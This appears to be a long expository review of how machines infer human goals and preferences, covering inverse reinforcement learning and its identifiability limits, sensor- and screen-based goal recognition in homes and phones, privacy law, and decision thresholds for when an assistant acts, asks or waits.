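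A model can match people's judgements about a goal and still be wrong, because observers also have limited time to think. In an experiment by Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability Bias*, 47 participants guessed which item an agent was collecting parts for. Full inverse planning, which takes into account every combination of parts that would make the item, had a correlation of 0.77 with their answers, compared with 0.92 for a model that favours plans that are easy to foresee. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the two models disagreed, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how they would compare on other tasks. But full inverse planning matched people worst when the agent had many parts left to collect, as one would expect if people consider only a few of the possible plans.

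### Foresight that varies with the situation

How far ahead people look also depends on the situation. A pedestrian might think about the whole route while on the pavement, but only about the next car while in the road. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds this variation to adversarial IRL, the method that taught the simulated ant to crawl. The program learns one reward and several policies. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of future steps and uses a rough estimate for everything after that. Another network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

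They tested the program on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, using episodes that were not in its training data.

| Method | Road crossing: actions predicted | Highway: actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
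| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the depth vary improved the predictions, but copying people's actions directly, without inferring any reward, predicted them better still. It is also unclear whether the new method finds a more accurate reward, because nobody knows the participants' real rewards. Its rewards correlated with those from standard adversarial IRL at about 0.75 and 0.86, nearly as high as the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. Most of the improvement seems to come from describing better how people act on much the same reward.

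The researchers also looked for links between foresight and personality, with mixed results. In more impulsive people, the depth shifted further down near a vehicle in the crossing task, but further up on the highway. The crossing trend was weak and could be chance, and the highway measure changed a lot when they retrained the program.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Each of these methods assumes a particular kind of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the errors and the reward cannot be learned together from behaviour without further assumptions.

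They describe a person by a reward $r$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. The observer sees the policy $\pi=p(r)$ and has to infer both $r$ and $p$ from it. Suppose the observer knows exactly what a woman does in every situation, including that she makes tea every afternoon. At least three combinations of reward and planner always fit her behaviour.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | How to help her |
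|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward | Put the kettle on |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Hide the tea |
| Habit | 0 for everything | Does the same thing whatever the reward | Nothing helps or harms her |

These are extreme cases, but more believable explanations also have opposites that fit the same behaviour. If she loves tea and forgets to make it one day in ten, an observer could also suppose that she hates tea and manages to avoid it only one day in ten. In general, if $p$ and $r$ fit her behaviour, so do the reverse of $p$ and $-r$.

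Reward shaping also lets different rewards fit the same behaviour, but watching the person in other environments can often show which reward is right. That doesn't work here, because all three explanations already fit what she would do in every environment.

The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful. Likewise, someone who only wants to predict when the woman will make tea can use any row of the table, but someone who wants to help her can't use just any row.

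### Whether simplicity picks the right explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, does not rule out the anti-rational explanation, even though that explanation seems needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation, $K$, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps.

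First, any explanation that fits can produce the person's policy, by applying the planner to the reward. The explanation therefore can't be much simpler than the policy. Second, a program for the policy needs only a few extra lines to become the habit explanation: ignore the reward and follow the policy. For some small number $c$:

$$K(\pi)\le K(p,r)+c\qquad\text{and}\qquad K(\text{habit})\le K(\pi)+c$$

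So the habit explanation is at most $2c$ longer than any other explanation, including the true one. The rational and anti-rational explanations in the table are nearly as short. Third, a realistic explanation has to specify when the person errs and by how much, which takes extra information. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. The realistic explanation is then much longer than the habit explanation, so a preference for simpler explanations favours the habit explanation.

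The size of $c$ depends on the programming language. In a language designed so that the single character "0" stands for the true explanation, that explanation is the simplest. But an observer would already have to know the true explanation to design such a language. In ordinary languages, the extra lines are short.

Small differences in length can matter, however. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. If reversing the planner and the reward took ten more bits, loving tea would be about 1,000 times as likely as hating it. Armstrong and Mindermann treat such explanations as equally simple, which understates the effect of a few bits. But which explanation is shorter could depend on details of the language unrelated to tea.

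The third step is the least secure, and they present it as a conjecture. They argue that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, so a realistic explanation must contain choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. They add that thinkers have failed for thousands of years to find a simple method of extracting people's values. That is weak evidence, because a short program can be very hard to find. Even if the conjecture were false, though, the realistic explanation would at best be about as short as the habit, so simplicity would not favour it by much.

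Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the habit, because the habit runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward favours the habit, whose reward is zero, and requiring a simple planner favours the rational and anti-rational explanations.

Looking inside the person's head might help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob bets as though his is even better, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. An observer who could see how she reached her decision would know whether she was counting cards or studying Bob. But the observer would first have to know which parts of her brain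 represent the cards and which represent Bob.

### Goal inference with unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after making any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of goal inference and considers it unsolved.

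He argues that predictive accuracy, the usual test of a model, can't show which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes. A perfectly accurate model reproduces every mistake, so a machine that followed it would only imitate the person. To do better, the machine has to distinguish the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour. In the road-crossing results, for example, the method that predicted people best inferred nothing about what they wanted.

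Christiano accepts that simple models of error work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company, where it is much less clear what a person who made no mistakes would do.

Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem. The complete table already includes their answers to every possible question, and the observer must still decide which answers to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Answers are useful evidence only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say and know what they want.

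### Small errors in the model of choice

In practice, observers make assumptions about how people choose, and these are never exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how much harm a slightly wrong assumption can do. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank every policy in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite.

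A wrong β does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred rewards, as it did for the cyclist. In the kitchen-doorway example, β also changed how sure the observer was of the goal. The result here is more reassuring because Skalse and Abate assume that the observer knows the policy exactly.

Small errors in the policy can cause large errors in the inferred preferences. Suppose someone slightly prefers tea and chooses it 50.2% of the time, but the observer records 49.8%. The observer then infers a preference for coffee, which is an error of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which choices change smoothly with the reward, including the softmax rule, can guarantee an error below 1, however small the mistake in the policy. In the tea example, this error does little harm, because someone who is nearly indifferent loses little by getting the wrong drink.

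Errors in the discount factor can have larger consequences. Suppose a runner is indifferent between an evening out today, worth 1, and finishing a race in 100 days. If she discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 a day, finishing the race is worth $1/0.99^{100}$, or 2.7. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.98 would infer that it is worth 7.5. If a wedding on the day of the race is worth 5 to her, the observer would advise her to miss the wedding, even though she values it more than the race.

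Skalse and Abate show that if the observer's assumed discount factor is wrong, however slightly, nothing can guarantee that the inferred reward is within a distance of less than 0.5 from the true one. At 0.5, the two rewards are almost unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove the same for errors about what each action leads to, as with the locked door, where the woman and the observer expect different things to happen when she pushes it.

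These are worst cases over all possible rewards, so typical errors may be much smaller. A short list of goals rules out most of the rewards that cause trouble. In the gem maze, which had only three goals, inverse plan search was right 73% of the time when its assumptions matched the simulated player and between 53% and 90% when they didn't. With five real people, it was right 79% of the time. The danger of large errors is greater when the observer tries to learn a detailed reward without limiting the possible rewards in this way.

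### Predicting choices in new situations

An observer who knows exactly what someone wants, and that they choose rationally, may still be unable to predict what they will do when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned how well each one works, and its goal is to help as many patients as possible. Doctors then start also giving patients a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of them had before. The AI's past behaviour fits at least two models of how the treatments work.

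| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate so far, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Success rate with the new drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate with the new drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI that believes the first model will choose B, and one that believes the second will choose A. The observer can rule out A only if B would be better under every model that fits the evidence. If $z$ is the new blood pressure, the condition is:

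$$P_B(z,\text{success})+P_A(z,\text{failure})-1>0$$

Here the left side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so A remains possible. If 90% of earlier patients had had this blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the left side would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could rule out A. Prediction is therefore easier when the new situation resembles ones that were common before. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer cannot rule out either treatment, whatever the AI has done before.

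The mathematics doesn't depend on the agent being an AI, so the same limits apply to a person who acts on beliefs about causes. Bellot and colleagues also show that no one can tell from behaviour alone whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person from another group would have fared equally well.

### Stating assumptions about rationality openly

Armstrong and Mindermann still see a way to infer preferences. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. The remedy is to find a small set of such assumptions and build them into the inference method.

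An observer can remove a lot of ambiguity by assuming that the woman dislikes burns and that she plans the same way near a hot stove as when making tea. If she pulls her hand away from the stove, the observer can reject the anti-rational explanation, because an anti-rational person would leave it there. To rule out the habit as well, the observer has to assume that what she does usually depends on what she wants.

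An observer can also state a limit on how large a mistake the person might make. Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case method allows this by considering every reward under which the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most some amount $t$. If the cyclist who always chooses a flat route of 13 minutes over a hilly one of 10 never errs, avoiding the hill must be worth at least 3 minutes to her. If her choice could be up to 2 minutes worse than the best one, avoiding the hill might be worth only 1 minute. If it could be 4 minutes worse, she might even like hills. The stated $t$ may be wrong, but stating it shows how much the conclusion depends on it.

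### Learning from tasks with known rewards

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes improving a model of choice either by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. To learn it, researchers need examples where they already know what the person wants, such as the cursor movements with known targets.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, use such examples without modelling choice at all. They train a neural network to go straight from behaviour to reward:

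$$\min_{f,\,g}\ E\Big[\big(g(s,f(\tau))-r(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

One part of the network, $f$, summarises the observed behaviour $\tau$. The other, $g$, uses this summary to predict the reward of any state $s$, and training reduces the gap between the prediction and the known reward $r(s)$. The network can learn from behaviour that isn't sensible, as long as the behaviour differs consistently from one goal to another. If a robot arm always reaches for the mirror image of its target, for example, the network can learn to reverse the error. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate an agent's goals from its errors, and the known rewards provide the missing information.

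In one experiment, a simulated arm only gestured towards the place where an object should go. An arm trained on the reward inferred from these gestures moved the object 82% of the way there on average, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the behaviour made no progress, because the gesturing arm never picked anything up. On a set of grid problems with several kinds of flawed planner, the inference method recovered nearly all of the possible reward.

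Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the method does as well as the behaviour allows, provided the new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. The method can also need a lot of data. In the object-moving task, with an arm that circled the wrong spot, training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each got the object 78% of the way, compared with 2% for 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. When the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes gave high rewards to useless states, and the trained arm exploited them.

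All the behaviour in these experiments came from programs. Researchers could collect similar data by giving people instructions, but people may make different mistakes when following instructions than when pursuing their own goals. For a decision such as whether to move house, nobody has a list of correct rewards to train on.

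## Turning sensor readings and screen activity into evidence about goals

Most of the recognisers described so far start from a list of actions, such as "fills the kettle", but a home supplies only sensor readings. A contact sensor on a cupboard detects that the door has opened, a motion sensor detects that something has moved, and a tag on a mug detects that the mug has moved. An intelligent environment is a home, room or device that senses activity and can act on it. It has to turn such readings into events (someone took a mug), events into activities (making a hot drink), and activities into goals (to have made tea).

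Other sensors give more detail but need more interpretation. A camera image is useful only once a program has identified the objects in it. A watch records acceleration, which a program can use to work out whether the wearer is walking or sitting. Screenshots are easier to interpret because they contain the names of apps and buttons.

Each step adds uncertainty. If $z$ is a reading, $a$ an action and $g$ a goal, the probability of the reading is a sum over everything the person might have done:

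$$P(z\mid g)=\sum_a P(z\mid a)\,P(a\mid g)$$

The second factor comes from the goal-recognition methods in earlier sections. The first describes how well the sensor works.

### Ten readings from one kitchen

Suppose the woman from the kitchen examples lives with her sister, and their sensors produce this log one evening.

| Time | Sensor | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 17:02 | Front door | Opened |
| 17:03 | Kitchen motion | Movement |
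| 17:03 | Kettle plug | Power on |
| 17:04 | Mug tag | Moved |
| 17:05 | Washing machine door | Opened |
| 17:06 | Hall motion | Movement |
| 17:06 | Fridge door | Opened |
| 17:07 | Washing machine door | Closed |
| 17:09 | Mug tag | Moved |
| 17:10 | Living-room motion | Movement |

The woman came home, switched on the kettle and took out a mug. She loaded the washing machine while the water heated, then made tea and carried it to the living room. Her sister, who was already at home, wandered into the kitchen at 17:06, looked in the fridge and took nothing.

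To recover this story, a program has to assign each reading to a task. No choice of cutting points in the log would separate the tea from the washing, because the woman did one in the middle of the other. If the program cuts the log into five-minute blocks, the kettle falls into one block and the last movement of the mug into the next. If it waits for a three-minute pause before starting a new episode, the whole log becomes one episode.

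On a screen, software can prevent some of this overlap. *From Events to Goals* (Niezen, van der Vlist and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a dialog box that blocks everything else until the user clicks OK or Cancel. A room doesn't restrict people in this way, and several people can use it at once.

The log doesn't record who caused each reading. With two residents, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways to divide the ten readings between them. Timing and distance make many of these unlikely. A program that assumes only one resident may conclude that the woman opened the fridge to get milk for her tea, even if the other resident opened it.

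Sensors also miss things. Suppose the tea caddy has a tag too, but the tag fails to register her taking out a teabag. In the first section's calculation, the probability of tea was 52% after she filled the kettle. If the tag detects 80% of movements, and nobody touches the caddy to make coffee or juice, the missing reading lowers that probability to 18%. If the tag detects only half of movements, the probability falls to 35%. A program that treats the missing reading as proof that nobody moved the caddy would wrongly rule tea out.

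Commercial devices have to make similar assumptions. According to Amazon's *How Do Alexa Occupancy Routines Work?*, its Echo speakers can treat a room as empty after about seven minutes without a signal, and then turn off the lights. Amazon's *What Is Presence Detection?* explains that the ultrasound sensor in these speakers mainly detects large movements such as walking, though some models can detect a person sitting still and reading. The other models could turn off the lights while someone is still reading in the room.

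Finally, some actions serve no goal worth inferring. The sister opened the fridge out of habit or boredom, but a program that must attribute every reading to a goal might infer that she was making a sandwich. The program should allow for idle actions by giving them some probability under every goal.

### Hand-built models, learned models and language models

*Goal Lifecycles and Ontological Models for Intention Based Assistive Living*, by Rafferty, Chen and colleagues, reviews the main ways researchers infer activities from sensor readings in homes that help older people live independently.

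A learned model finds patterns in recorded sensor readings, which are usually labelled with what people were doing. It can represent uncertainty and timing, so it can learn that a kettle often boils two minutes before someone moves a mug. But it needs a lot of data, and what it learns in one home may not apply in another, where the mugs may be kept in a different room.

A hand-built model resembles a plan library. Experts write the rules for each activity, so the model needs no training data, and people can check how it reached an answer. But like a plan library, it has trouble with people who do things in their own way, and it handles uncertainty badly. Some researchers have tried to reduce the work of writing rules by extracting the steps and objects for each activity from how-to guides on the web.

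Rafferty and colleagues propose starting from the goals instead of the sensors, partly because they expect this to require fewer sensors. In their hand-built model, getting a cup can be part of making tea, which can be part of getting enough to eat and drink that day. Some goals end when the person achieves them, while others, such as controlling blood pressure, continue indefinitely. The model also records whether the person is pursuing a goal, has suspended it or needs help with it. The suspended state would suit the woman in the log, who interrupts her tea-making to load the washing machine. But the system still has to infer the suspension from the sensor readings, and the model's structure doesn't make that easier.

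Researchers don't have to write such rules when they use a language model. They either give it raw readings or first use smaller programs to turn the readings into text such as "the user is walking near a bus stop". But the model has no information about how often a particular tag fails or what a particular family does on Tuesdays. Two recent systems add such personal information in different ways.

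### ProAgent: deciding when to look

A camera can capture much of what simple sensors miss, but constant filming soon drains the battery of smart glasses. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses lower-power sensors to decide when the camera should take a picture.

The wearer's phone tracks location, movement and sound all the time, while the camera normally takes one picture a minute. When the wearer starts moving, or comes near a place such as a shop or station, the camera switches to one picture every five seconds. A model that interprets both images and text then judges whether the wearer needs help. If so, the camera stays at the faster rate, and otherwise it slows down again. The system then ignores repeats of the same cue for 20 seconds, so that a long walk doesn't keep speeding the camera up.

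The model also receives a transcript of any conversation, a short history, and statements the wearer wrote, such as "I am price-sensitive". To avoid overloading the model, a smaller program identifies the objects in view, infers the type of scene from them, and selects only the statements relevant to that scene. The model describes what the wearer seems to be doing and decides whether to help. It can use 20 tools, including bus timetables and price comparisons.

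Before showing the result, the system checks whether the view has stayed steady from one picture to the next. A steady view suggests that the wearer is looking at something rather than just walking past. It also drops suggestions that closely resemble recent ones. Without these checks, the system showed nearly twice as many messages and was no better overall at recognising when people wanted help.

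To test ProAgent, 20 students and researchers in five cities, with an average age of 24, recorded 92 hours of daily life. They then watched their recordings and marked when they would have wanted help, and what kind. ProAgent judged when to help up to 27.7% more accurately than five alternatives that Yang and colleagues built from earlier methods, and it made up to 20.5% fewer unwanted suggestions. These are the largest differences from any of the five, so its advantage over the best alternative was smaller.

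Removing parts of the system lowered its F1 score, which combines the share of its suggestions that people wanted with the share of wanted help that it offered. The score fell by 21.2% without the recent history, by 21.2% when the model no longer influenced how often the camera took pictures, by 15.1% without the personal statements, and by only 3.1% without the cues from cheap sensors.

The same 20 people rated the help that ProAgent generated from the recordings. Three quarters found it useful, and 85% said they would use such a system in daily life. None described it as intrusive, though a quarter were neutral. These ratings are encouraging, but people were judging suggestions about events that had already happened, and a message that seems reasonable on a recording might still be annoying in the middle of a conversation.

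ProAgent made many of its unwanted suggestions after recognising the activity correctly but misjudging what the person wanted. For example, it compared prices for someone who was looking at cheap everyday goods but wanted comparisons only for expensive ones, and it gave bus times to people at stops they rarely used. When the system learned from wearers' spoken feedback, unwanted suggestions fell by 5.8%. Some suggestions counted as errors may have been acceptable, since participants sometimes welcomed help they hadn't thought to mark.

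### Act2Intention: from taps to tasks

Phone screen data avoids some of the problems of the kitchen log, because usually only one person uses the phone and the software records every tap. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this data to infer "intentions", which are short goals such as "Order a no-ice Starbucks Latte via Meituan" (Meituan is a Chinese delivery app).

A phone manufacturer recruited 90 people in spring 2024 and recorded their taps, typing and screenshots. Each time they switched apps, the recorder prompted them to state what they were trying to do. This produced 13,149 intentions in people's own words, later edited to remove private details and make the wording consistent. The full collection contains 72,511 intentions and more than 700,000 actions across 52 apps. Language models generated the other 59,362 intentions, and a program carried them out on simulated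 phones. When ten people rated a small sample for realism on a scale from 1 to 5, the real intentions scored 4.19 on average, and the two sets of generated ones 3.91 and 3.55.

The system uses four models in sequence. The first describes each action in words, using the screenshots from before and after it. The second groups these descriptions into episodes and states the intention behind each episode. The third predicts the next intention from up to 50 earlier ones, the time and a profile of the user. If the user accepts the suggestion, the fourth carries it out.

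Yan and colleagues tested the system only on real intentions. The table shows how often the second model found the exact start and end of an episode, and how closely its statement of the intention matched the person's own in meaning, where 1 is identical. Familiar users are people whose earlier behaviour was in the training data.

| Model | Episodes correct, familiar users | Episodes correct, new users | Meaning, familiar users | Meaning, new users |
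|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 6.1% | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the collection | 97.3% | 84.6% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.6% | 68.8% | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Training made the small Llama model much better at finding episodes. After training, two other small models, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, found every episode correctly for familiar users. The task was easier than these results suggest, because the recorder started a new episode whenever someone switched apps, and each description names the app. The models also worked from reference descriptions of the actions. When another model generated the descriptions from screenshots instead, the Alibaba model's accuracy fell from 100% to about 93%.

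Stating the intention was harder. For new users, the trained Llama model was hardly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model without special training. Many low scores came from vague answers rather than wrong ones. For example, a model that answered "order coffee" would lose marks for not mentioning the latte, the lack of ice or the app.

Inferring a person's past intentions made their next one much easier to predict. With these inferred intentions, the trained Alibaba model chose the right category of intention, out of about 120, in 50% of cases, compared with 8.5% when it predicted directly from the list of actions. The list could be extremely long, and most of the taps in it were little help in predicting what the person would do next.

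The complete system predicted and carried out the right task 22.7% of the time at best. When given the person's true intention, it succeeded 47.6% of the time, so it would fail at more than half the tasks even with perfect inference. Showing only the predictions that another model rated as fairly reliable raised the success rate to 29.4% but cut the number of suggestions by 60%. Nobody has yet tested whether real users welcome the suggestions.

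### What home assistants do without a request

The assistants on sale in late 2026 mostly recognise people and events. Amazon announced Omnisense alongside its new Echo devices in autumn 2025. The system combines a camera, microphones, ultrasound and changes in Wi-Fi signals. In Amazon's examples, Alexa acts without a request when it starts a morning routine on recognising a certain person, or warns that the garage is unlocked after 10 p.m. An Echo Show can also greet people who walk up to it and show them information. If the owner connects an Oura health-tracking ring, Alexa can suggest a workout or a bedtime.

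AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, says Alexa+ can learn the patterns of a home, but its examples, which involve a morning routine and a garage, could both work with simple rules. An earlier Alexa feature, Hunches, came closer to inferring what people want. Stacey on IoT, a smart-home news site, described it as tracking what people normally do at home and suggesting their usual actions.

In October 2026, Amazon added a speaker with a camera, the Echo Studio with Home Camera (Amazon, 2026). It can explain the rules on a board-game box or recognise a box of cereal so the owner can reorder it. In these examples, the person holds up the object or wants to order something, so Alexa hardly has to infer a goal.

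According to Google's *Gemini for Home*, its home assistant can recognise that a delivery driver is leaving a parcel on the porch, rather than just detecting "a person" and "a package". Subscribers to the most expensive plan receive such descriptions in alerts, along with a summary of the day called a Home Brief. Since May 2026, owners have also been able to start an automation by describing an event, such as "Raccoon near trash bin" or "Person takes out the trash" (Google, 2026). The assistant then acts without a further request, but the owner has already decided what it should do. Google advises owners to describe only what a camera can clearly see, which excludes most goals.

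A system that recognises events and leaves the owner to decide what follows avoids many wrong guesses about what people want, but it still gives the owner a detailed record of what other people do.

### People who did not agree to be observed

Sensors can record people who never agreed to them, as may be true of the sister in the kitchen log. If the system can tell where the woman is from her phone, it can attribute the remaining readings to her sister and infer when the sister is at home, how often she opens the fridge and whether she is up at night. Google suggests asking its assistant "When did the nanny come home?", and an Amazon executive told Fortune (2025) that Alexa+ could report how many guests had stopped by. Screenshots raise the same problem, because a screenshot of a chat includes messages from someone who may not know a program is reading them.

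Processing data on a person's own devices keeps more of it away from companies. ProAgent's model took about four seconds to respond on a small computer that could sit in someone's home. That is fast enough for most purposes, since the periods in which participants would have accepted help lasted 2.8 minutes on average. However, the prototype used Google's online services to find nearby places, so running the model at home didn't keep the wearer's location private. Local processing also doesn't stop one member of a household from monitoring another. Yang and colleagues suggest using lights or sounds to alert bystanders when the sensors are on, but this wouldn't give them a way to refuse.

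The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to collect no more than they need. It gives extra protection to sensitive information, including health data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. A log of fridge-door openings and night-time movement could therefore count as health data if a company used it to infer an illness.

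Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 added two other bans and kept all the existing ones.

The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythms. An employer could not use a camera to judge whether workers are frustrated, but the ban would not stop it from using screenshots to infer which task they are trying to finish. The GDPR would still apply to the screenshots.

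Elsewhere, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Its definition of emotion recognition also includes inferring *intentions* from biometric data, so it could cover a shop camera that uses people's movements to guess whether they plan to steal. Organisations that use such systems generally have to tell the people exposed to them. This duty is one of the transparency rules that have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. The July amendment postponed the stricter duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those for emotion recognition start in December 2027.

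These laws give the sister little protection from the woman herself. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, although the Court of Justice decided in 2014 that a home security camera filming a public street isn't covered by this exemption. Companies that process a household's data must still follow the GDPR. The AI Act's duties for users of AI systems also exclude personal, non-professional use, so the Act doesn't require a private person running such a system at home to tell visitors about it.

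## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

Suppose a system in the woman's kitchen can switch on the kettle. When she turns left in the doorway, the system infers that she probably wants tea. It could boil the water, ask her first, or do nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts an intervention as proactive only if the system chose something the person didn't specify, such as the task or the moment. Boiling the water on a timer she set last night wouldn't be proactive, because she chose both the task and the time.

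To choose well, the system needs to estimate how likely she is to want tea, how much the help would benefit her if she does, and how much it would bother her if she doesn't.

### Thresholds for acting and asking

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, turned this into a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Let $p$ be the probability that the person has the goal $G$ that the system could help with. The system can act ($A$) or wait ($W$), and the person either has the goal or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes, each with a utility between 0 and 1. The expected utilities of acting and waiting are:

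$$EU(A)=p\,u(A,G)+(1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(W)=p\,u(W,G)+(1-p)\,u(W,\neg G)$$

The system should act when the first is larger. Setting them equal gives the threshold:

$$p^*=\frac{u(W,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(W,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(W,G)]}$$

The system should act only when the probability that the person wants help is at least h / (h + b), where h is the harm done by unwanted help and b is the benefit of wanted help. If the harm is twice the benefit, the person must be at least twice as likely to want the help as not.

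Horvitz then added asking as a third option. A question is usually less annoying than unwanted help, but less convenient than getting the right help straight away. The table gives one possible set of utilities for the kettle.

| | She wants tea | She doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8*p* |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1*p* |
| Wait | 0.6 | 1 | 1 − 0.4*p* |

If the system can't ask, it should act when $p$ is above 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67. If it can ask, there are two thresholds. Compared with waiting, asking gains 0.3 if she wants tea and loses 0.2 if she doesn't, so it is better when $p$ is above 0.2/0.5, or 0.40. Compared with asking, acting gains 0.1 if she wants tea and loses 0.6 if she doesn't, so it is better when $p$ is above 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The system should therefore wait below 0.40, ask between 0.40 and 0.86, and act above 0.86.

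In the kitchen-doorway example, the posterior probability of tea after one left turn was 0.87 with β = 1 and 0.50 with β = 0.25. The system switches on the kettle in the first case and asks in the second, and only the assumed β differs between them.

Overestimating β reduces expected utility more here than underestimating it. If the correct posterior is 0.50 and the system acts, its expected utility is 0.60, compared with 0.85 for asking. If the correct posterior is 0.87 and the system asks, it loses less than 0.01. A system that assigned equal prior probability to both values of β would give tea a 66% probability after the left turn, and would ask.

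Asking isn't always worth considering. If each question left her a further 0.14 worse off, perhaps because she was on the phone, asking would not be the best option at any value of $p$.

### LookOut

Horvitz used the rule in LookOut, a prototype for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting or see their calendar. Its text classifier had learned from about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't, and it kept learning from what the user did. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. Users could change the utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

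LookOut also offered less precise help when it was less certain. If it couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week instead of guessing at an appointment.

Even correct help can come too early. Horvitz found that people spent longer reading longer messages, up to a point, before they turned to the calendar. LookOut therefore delayed its offer according to the length of the message. If the user didn't answer a question, LookOut withdrew after a while, waiting longer when it had estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help.

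According to Mutlu's lecture *AI as Design Material*, Microsoft never released LookOut, but the same pattern is common in later products. Google Maps, for example, changes the route automatically when a road is closed, asks before switching to a faster route, and otherwise only shows the traffic. Horvitz didn't report how often users agreed with LookOut's decisions, so the argument for the rule depends more on its logic than on evidence from the prototype.

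### Timing, reversibility and permission

A threshold is reliable only if its utilities are accurate, and these change with the situation. If the woman is concentrating on something else, a noisy kettle might lower the utility of unwanted action from 0.2 to 0. The threshold for acting then rises from 0.86 to 0.89, so asking becomes better than acting at a posterior of 0.87. If she is in a hurry, going without help when she wants tea might be worth only 0.3. The threshold for asking then falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

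Urgency can also change what a system should do when nobody answers. LookOut went away if the user didn't respond, and a user who ignores a question about a meeting is probably busy. Mutlu describes an Apple Watch feature that detects a possible fall, asks whether the wearer is all right, and calls the emergency services if there is no answer within 60 seconds, when the wearer may be unconscious.

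A mistake does less harm if it is easy to reverse. If the woman can switch off an unwanted kettle with one touch, the utility of unwanted action might be 0.7. The system should then act if the probability that she wants the kettle on is above 0.50. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recommend letting people postpone, reject or change what a system suggests, mainly so that they stay in control. They haven't tested their recommendations, but the calculation gives another reason for this one, since a system can help more often when its mistakes are easy to correct.

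Some actions need permission however useful they seem. In a simple utility calculation, a large enough expected benefit could justify ordering groceries with someone's bank card without their consent. Tang and colleagues prevent this by keeping a record of what the person has authorised and ruling out all other actions before the calculation begins. Only explicit consent, or its withdrawal, can change the record, so inferring that the person would be willing to let the system order groceries doesn't authorise it to do so.

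### The value of more information

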